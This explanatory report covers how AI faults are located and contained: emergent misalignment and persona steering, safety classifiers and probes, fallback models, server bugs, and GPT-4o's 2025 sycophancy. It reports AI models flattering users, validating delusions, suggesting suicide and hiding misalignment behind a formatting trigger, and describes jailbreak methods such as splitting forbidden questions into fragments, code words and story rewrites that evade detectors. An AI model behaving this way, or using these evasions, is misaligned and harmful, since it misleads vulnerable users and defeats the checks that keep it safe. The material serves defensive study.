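Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a trait that someone has named, such as flattery. As Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) explain in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, one instructs the model to show the trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another. The vector is the difference between the average activations at some layer:

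*v* = mean *h*(with trait) − mean *h*(without trait)

An operator can then measure how far new activations lie along this direction, or steer the model with *v* as with a feature. The method requires neither an autoencoder nor an earlier version of the model. However, the operator has to think of a trait before computing its vector, whereas comparing features can reveal a change that nobody named beforehand.

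The model also has to be able to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples, which left no examples to average, so they took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model instead. They concluded that persona vectors are more informative as a probe of how a model's behavior is organized than as a way to control it.

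Anthropic's researchers also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so training should change the weights less to produce it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models fine-tuned to flatter users or to invent facts. Without steering, the models scored 89 to 100 percent on the trait they had been trained to show. With the strongest steering, they still scored 28 to 76 percent for flattery and 70 to 95 percent for invented facts.

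The vector for invented facts had a larger effect on harmful requests. In one model, it reduced the share that succeeded on a standard test from 72 to 4 percent. This happens to be an improvement, and it may only undo damage from the fine-tuning, which had made the models refuse less. But in another model, the flattery vector raised the share from 8 to 12 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small increase may be chance. The large decrease is less likely to be chance because all three models showed one.

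### Blocking the persona during training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the persona is present before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations between the two instructions pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code.

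Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. These results support OpenAI's explanation, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, which may account for some of the drop in misaligned answers.

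*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in one experiment with bad medical advice, trying to block the persona by steering the model away from it during training increased the misalignment.

A developer can avoid much of the problem more simply by stopping fine-tuning earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. At the last checkpoint without misalignment, they had learned an average of 93 percent of the task.

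### Recovery with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues repaired the misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it further on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers describe the remaining case as ambiguous. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, although 35 steps of four examples would be 140. By any of these counts, the repair took only 2 to 3 percent as many examples as the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment.

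Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice suppressed the spread of the misbehavior more than it reversed the original training.

Other groups have also found that a little good data can greatly reduce misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low rates of misalignment in three open models after most kinds of further training on good answers. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an almost immediate recovery depended partly on superficial features of the training data. Once the researchers evened out these features, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

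Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers, far more than OpenAI had used. The model looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions. But when instructed to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in three training runs), while an unmodified GPT-4o gave none.

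The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single dataset. When 90 percent of that dataset was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the ordinary questions and 25 percent of the time with the Python instruction. The good examples suppressed the fault on ordinary questions but didn't remove it. OpenAI tested its repaired model on a wider set of misbehaviors, but a developer would also need to test it on prompts that resemble the bad training data, which is difficult without knowing which data caused the fault.

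### Locating a fact did not show where to edit it

On a spacecraft, finding the faulty part usually tells engineers where to make the repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact likewise shows where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could reproduce correctly.

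Each fact was located by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Activations from the undisturbed run are then copied into the noisy run, a few neighboring layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

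Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, in the layer that the editing method normally uses, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Edits in the early and middle layers worked well even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere.

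The later studies of emergent misalignment found similar gaps, even though GPT-J is an old, small model and a city is much simpler than a persona. In Vetter and colleagues' study, the features that changed most weren't the best for steering. Nadaf could prevent misalignment by blocking certain directions during training, but three attempts to edit the persona out of the finished model's weights did not remove the tendency. OpenAI's method partly avoids this problem by testing what each candidate feature does when turned up or down. These tests show where steering works, which may not be where fine-tuning changed the weights.

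### Layers that compensate for one another

Another common way to locate a fault is to switch off a part and see what stops working. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Hydra Effect* on a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the correct answer, and other layers that normally suppress the leading answer did so less.

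In the middle of the network, these two effects together made up for about 70 percent of the loss. If a layer had added 10 points to the correct answer's score, removing it would lower the final score by only about 3 points. An engineer who judged the layer by that drop would greatly underestimate its normal role. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the answer should be attributed to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that take over, but they left the question open.

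Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, that layers also counteract each other even when nothing has been removed. They measured the angle between what each layer adds to the running total and what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the next layer partly reversed the previous one's contribution, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as it continued. The next layer also corrected more when the previous layer's contribution was larger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers have to turn a feature up so far before the model's behavior changes.

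### What counts as a faulty component

A spacecraft valve has one designed function, and the craft can often stop using a suspect valve, as Deep Space 1 did with two of its thruster valves. Spacecraft also have backups for parts that fail, but designers decide in advance which backup replaces which part.

The toxic persona feature is better understood as a control that influences the model's behavior than as a faulty component like a stuck valve. It existed before the fine-tuning that caused the trouble, and a model that writes fiction presumably needs some representation of villains. The fault is that the model now uses the feature when someone asks for ordinary advice. Turning the feature down may stop the symptom, but it may also affect legitimate uses, and it leaves the altered weights in place.

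Developers could try to build models with more clearly separated parts. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with dangerous uses to modules that an operator can switch on or off. Such a module is closer to a spacecraft part, because the developer decides what it will contain before training. The method would help less with a fault like emergent misalignment, which nobody planned and which affects many subjects at once.

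### An easier case than deployment

Wang and colleagues say their case was easier than a realistic audit in several ways. They already knew about the misbehavior, could reproduce it easily, and had test questions from Betley's group and a grader that could recognize it. They also had the model from just before a short, narrow round of training, so few other things had changed. After months of varied training, many more features would differ, and an autoencoder trained on the earlier model might no longer fit the later one.

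To relax one of these conditions, they left out the test questions and compared the features' activity only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activity increased most. A person could read descriptions of all 100 and might well become suspicious, but the steering test still requires knowing which behavior to measure.

An outside auditor may not have the earlier model. Activation-matched finetuning can supply a substitute without requiring a named feature, but it doesn't locate internal causes.

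Wang and colleagues also came across a real fault that nobody had injected. An internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. Their test questions revealed this because some happened to cover such users. Any prepared set of questions will miss many other faults. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some faults appear only across the full range of real use, and describes a way to find them from how users respond.

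## Screening live traffic and falling back to a safer mode

Some faults appear only in real use, so companies also screen conversations as they happen. Most published work on live screening concerns misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak can still produce an answer. The weakness in the model's refusals is a training fault that stays dormant until a jailbreak activates it. A separate detector then has to stop the answer. Like a satellite's battery rules, it can act without identifying the cause.

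### A cheap detector in front of an expensive one

Anthropic's first system used two additional language models as classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these two models increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that system. Some attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments, for example across the functions of a computer program, and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a single classifier to check the prompt and answer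 together. Satellite rules that check one reading at a time have the same weakness as the earlier pair of classifiers, which checked the prompt and answer separately.

The new classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the old pair, so the researchers built a cascade, in which a lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate one. Their first version used a small language model in front, which needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the second model and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. Because the small model ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's total compute.

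Replacing the small model with a probe removed nearly all of that extra computation, because the probe reads activations the chatbot already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters.

The probe scores an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, and a single odd token shouldn't stop the answer. The researchers therefore average the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens during training and keep a running average in use. Averaging serves the same purpose as waiting for ten low voltage readings in a row on a satellite. If the average crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's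 at 0.45.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the old pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Production requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
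| Cascade with a small model in front | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe in front | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The paper compares the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but its own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, which makes the reduction about a third.

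The refusal rate for the last design comes from a month-long trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since adopted the arrangement for Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe screens every request to that model and passes anything it flags to a second model.

### Long prompts and disguised attacks

A probe can do well on inputs like its training examples and fail on others. Google DeepMind encountered this problem while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds of prompts, including some of up to a million tokens.

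The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. This fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the signal. If each harmless token scores −1 and each token of a 100-token attack scores +10, adding the attack to a 900,000-token prompt raises the average by only about 0.001.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution but causes false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt would then raise a false alarm 0.01 percent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 9 percent of the time. One such probe caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44 percent of the harmless long prompts.

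The researchers chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to judge each prompt.

| Test inputs | Averaging probe | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **False alarms (%)** | | | |
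| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Missed attacks (%)** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
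| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The new design solved most of the problem with long prompts without being trained on any. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Neither the probe nor the language model detected disguised attacks well. For the last row, the researchers asked another Gemini model to work each attack into a story, and the probe missed more than 40% of them. A determined attacker would try many versions, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the detector.

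In their cascade, which differs somewhat from Anthropic's, the probe alone decides clear cases, whether attacks or ordinary traffic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only those in between. When about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash did slightly better than Flash, although the error bars are wide. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a detector can score well and still miss many attacks.

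### How rare attacks are

The researchers weighted false alarms so heavily because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector flags 95 percent of the harmful requests and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are true.

Now suppose a second detector reads only those 10,095 requests, and keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 46 percent. The same result follows from multiplying odds:

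odds that an alarm is real = odds that a request is harmful × (*d*₁ / *f*₁) × (*d*₂ / *f*₂)

Here *d* is a detector's detection rate and *f* is its false alarm rate. The odds that a random request is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. A flag from the first detector multiplies these odds by *d*/*f* = 0.95/0.001 = 950, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90. After both flags, the odds are about 0.855 to 1, which is a 46 percent probability that the request is harmful.

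The second detector also reduces the number of attacks caught from 95 to about 86, and it can't recover the five that the first one missed. The layered protection on Earth Observing One worked differently, because a second processor could act if the main computer failed to respond. When either layer can act, adding a layer catches more faults but raises more false alarms. In a cascade, a request is treated as suspicious only if both detectors flag it, so adding a stage catches fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms. An operator who wants to catch what the cascade misses needs a separate defense, such as reviewing stored conversations later.

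The calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently. If both tend to mistake toxicology homework for a weapons request, the second might also flag 10 percent of the first's false alarms instead of 1 percent, and precision would fall to 8 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers, and that using the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks. But they measured this agreement on attempted attacks, whereas precision depends mostly on how the detectors treat harmless requests.

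The production figures are more useful here. The probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent. Since almost all of the traffic was presumably harmless, the second stage must have cleared about 99 percent of the probe's false alarms. This figure already accounts for any errors the two detectors share, because the second stage saw only exchanges the probe had flagged.

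Anthropic set the probe's threshold much lower than in the example so that it would miss fewer attacks. At 10 million requests a day, the probe would forward 550,000, and the system would refuse 5,000. If 100 requests were harmful, at most 2 percent of the refusals would be correct. With so many false alarms, the automatic response has to be mild. JPL's rules for spacecraft similarly require that a fault response not endanger the craft if the alarm is false.

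### Switching to a weaker model

Letting a less capable model answer a flagged request is milder than refusing it. Anthropic introduced this fallback with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifiers flag, and that the user is told. At launch, the fallback was used in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

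Like safe mode, this fallback preserves the essentials: the conversation continues, but in the flagged areas the user gets only what the weaker model can do. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

A spacecraft can enter safe mode for almost any serious problem, even one its designers didn't foresee, but the fallback responds only to a classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, says that an overload or server error on the first model doesn't trigger it. A serving fault that silently corrupts answers wouldn't trigger it either, unless the corrupted text looked dangerous. The weaker model is safer only in that an attacker can do less with it. If the stronger model flatters its users, the weaker one may well do so too, because it comes from the same developer.

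A spacecraft in safe mode waits for engineers to diagnose the problem, whereas in the chatbot the user decides what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which describes the same mechanism for two other models, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This pause is the closest equivalent to safe mode, except that the person who decides how to continue may be the attacker, though the classifiers also check the next attempt.

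Anthropic's staff diagnose faults later, across many conversations. The company keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a diagnosis that began with a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored access on July 1. In the meantime, it tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass hadn't exposed any ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic also repaired the protection around the model by training a new classifier, much as satellite operators might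 add a rule after an incident. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Who bears the false alarms

A spacecraft that enters safe mode needlessly can lose days of observations, whereas a needless fallback gives one user a weaker answer. That matters little if it happens rarely and at random, but these false alarms are concentrated among people whose work resembles misuse. Osmani, a software engineer, lists a statistics calculator for clinical trial data among the harmless requests that went to the weaker model. A biologist may meet the fallback many times a day while most other users never do, so an average over all sessions doesn't show how unevenly the false alarms are distributed.

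Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a disguised attack would have to look very innocent to get through. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists can't yet rely on the model for their research.

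The 85 percent reduction shows how imprecise the first classifier was. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after miss rates, so it is unclear how many more attacks now get through.

### An agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent or switching its model partway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted half of the old ones when a classifier flags a file the agent has just read. If the agent stops, the records are split between two places. If a weaker model takes over, it has to work out what the first model has already done.

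According to Anthropic's guide for developers, if the first model's answer is already streaming to the customer, the weaker model continues from the text written so far. It doesn't get the first model's reasoning from that answer, or any tool calls in it meant for the customer's own software to run, so it has no record of a call that the software has already started. The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 had a similar problem after it missed the ion engine's confirmation.

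The fallback can also fail. If the weaker model is overloaded, the agent gets a refusal. A new classifier that flags a common coding task could cause such an overload by sending many agents to the weaker model at once. Hyrax (2026), a company blog post that cites Anthropic's documentation, warns that code which continues a task after a tool call often builds a new request and can silently omit the fallback setting. Web pages and files can also trigger the classifiers, so an attacker might be able to interrupt an agent by planting alarming text where the agent will read it.

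Spacecraft designers decide beforehand which maneuvers, such as an engine burn into orbit, the craft must finish despite an alarm. The operator of an agent could similarly decide, for each kind of step, whether the agent should finish the step, undo it or pause when an alarm goes off. In the database example, the safest response is probably to finish copying, delete nothing more and wait for a person.

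*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a gate of this kind for AI on small satellites. Before the satellite carries out an action, the gate checks it against limits such as a battery charge above 20 percent and a collision risk below one in 10,000. If the action breaks a less serious limit, the gate substitutes a safe default action and notifies the ground. If it breaks a serious one, the gate cancels the action and can put the satellite into safe mode. The design exists only in simulation, and it depends on limits that software can check by calculation. An operator can write such limits for which folders a coding agent may change, but not for whether its summary of a report is honest.

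A degraded mode also needs someone with the authority and time to order it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. Those documents identify nobody who may pause, restrict or reroute the agents, although they do identify someone who may temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have such people without disclosing it. On Deep Space 1, by contrast, ground controllers could disable the Remote Agent with a single command.

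The analysis also identifies a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions. Monitoring this slow can help people investigate afterwards, but it can't prevent a harmful action that takes seconds. To prevent such an action, the operator needs a check that runs before it.

### Outside assessments

Most of the performance figures for these systems come from the companies that built them. Outsiders have also tested Fable 5's classifiers, but Anthropic published the results. The testers looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole class of dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic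 later reported that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the classifiers from before and after the June change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

A bounty can miss a universal jailbreak. No participant found one for the earlier cascade with a small model in front, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

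These tests all concerned people who misuse a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied the risk that models themselves act against their developers' intentions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of that risk for AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

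## Two faults in deployed chatbots

A classifier that screens for dangerous requests doesn't detect when a chatbot's answers get worse. In 2025, this happened to Anthropic and OpenAI models that millions of people were using, and each company published an account of what went wrong. Anthropic had a serving fault, in the systems that run the model, and OpenAI had a training fault.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

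Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and early September of that year. Anthropic ran its Claude models on three types of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It offered the models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

On August 5, the first bug began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts. Some users complained of worse answers early that month, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On August 25 and 26, software changes introduced two more bugs. One corrupted the output of TPU servers, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The other could drop the most probable next token from the candidates.

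On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to the long-prompt servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, these servers received 16 percent of all requests to Sonnet 4. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

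The growing number of complaints led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August. It found and fixed the bugs at different times:

| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Token selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | August 5 | August 25 | August 25–26 |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Symptom | Worse answers | Foreign characters, syntax errors in code | Likeliest token sometimes missing |
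| First fix | September 4 | September 2 | September 4 |
| Last fix | September 18 | September 2 | September 12 |

### Why the investigation took weeks

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and deployed the change to a small group. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change the final score.

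The test scores were also too noisy. If a test draws 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80 percent correctly, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model failed all of them, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. The 16 percent peak could have produced a visible drop, but only in a test whose questions passed through the same router as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

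The overlapping bugs made the complaints hard to interpret. From August 25, Sonnet 4 had both the routing bug and the corruption bug, and possibly the selection bug too. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's routing change.

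When there are several faults, fixing one can also make the investigation look finished too early. Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had found and resolved two issues, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later, the company added that the second issue also affected Opus 3, which had been running the faulty code all along.

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Spacecraft engineers may also have too little data, but because the craft has few sensors or a slow radio link rather than because of privacy rules.

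### A compiler bug behind a workaround

The selection bug had the longest history. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. For example, the most probable token might have a probability of 0.4010 at 32 bits, which rounds to 0.4004 at 16 bits. If one operation sets the cutoff at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below the cutoff.

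Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a different operation, approximate top-*k*, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. This operation is allowed to make small errors among improbable tokens, but with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

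This bug was hard to reproduce because its behavior changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

### One request on several types of chip

Consistency-based diagnosis suits this incident because the weights specify what every chip should compute. Engineers can run the same request on different chips and treat a discrepancy as a conflict.

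The following is an illustration, and Anthropic doesn't describe its own investigation in these terms. Suppose each platform has two parts, a calculation that computes the probability of each possible next token and a selection that picks a token. The router is a separate part. An engineer sends every platform the prompt "The capital of France is" at temperature zero. The GPU and Trainium servers answer "Paris", but the TPU server answers "Lyon".

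| Invented observation | Conflict |
| --- | --- |
| TPU and GPU choose different tokens | {TPU calculation, TPU selection, GPU calculation, GPU selection} |
| TPU and Trainium choose different tokens | {TPU calculation, TPU selection, Trainium calculation, Trainium selection} |
| TPU gives "Paris" the correct probability of 0.98 but drops it from the candidates | {TPU selection} |

The first two observations leave six minimal diagnoses: the TPU calculation alone, the TPU selection alone, or any of four pairs of one GPU part and one Trainium part. The pairs are unlikely because both platforms would have to make the same mistake, though this might happen if they shared faulty code. The third observation leaves only the TPU selection, as in the compiler bug. If the TPU calculation had instead given a Thai word a high probability, and a trusted calculation from the same weights had given it almost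 none, the conflict would be {TPU calculation}, which would resemble the corruption bug.

The routing bug needs a different check, because replaying prompts directly on each chip bypasses the router. The results could all agree while users still got bad answers. A log entry that shows a short request on a long-prompt server contradicts the routing rule, which gives the conflict {router}. An engineer can check this without reading the conversation.

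Replays don't need to use private conversations either, because the engineer can write the prompts. But the engineer has to allow for harmless differences between the answers. A debugging guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends setting the temperature to zero before investigating the hardware, because many false alarms come from random word choice. Even then, rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and the answers may diverge from there. It is therefore safer to give every platform the same finished text and compare the token probabilities at each position.

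Reproducing an intermittent bug can require many replays. If a bug affected one replay in 100, an engineer would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appeared only with certain batch sizes, even a million replays of single prompts might miss it, so engineers would have to reproduce realistic traffic as well as the prompt.

Anthropic did use one comparison of this kind, but only after engineers had narrowed the search to one operation. It gave the compiler's developers a short program that triggered the top-*k* bug on TPUs but returned correct results on an ordinary processor.

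OpenAI compared hardware more systematically in October 2025, after users complained about its coding agent Codex. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), the company ran the same tests on each type of hardware and took some older machines out of service because they did slightly worse. It also added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. This avoids some of the privacy problem, because the user chooses to submit the conversation.

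The Codex team found several small faults within a week, but no single large one. In one, which resembled Claude's Thai greetings, Codex switched to another language in the middle of an answer. The cause this time was a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and it affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also found that a software change had added two newline characters to each request, but these made no difference to performance. An exact comparison will produce many harmless discrepancies like this one, and someone has to test each discrepancy to find out whether it matters.

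The investigation missed a fault that Fitch, a Codex user, traced to the program that runs on the user's own computer. Comparing OpenAI's servers could not have revealed it. The fault could silently change the settings that Codex passed to other programs. The first affected version came out on October 1, but Fitch didn't report the cause until January 2026.

### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

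OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

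Users soon complained widely that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, and the critics included AI experts and former technology executives (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI monitored feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

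Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who don't have it. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

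OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured it.

### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

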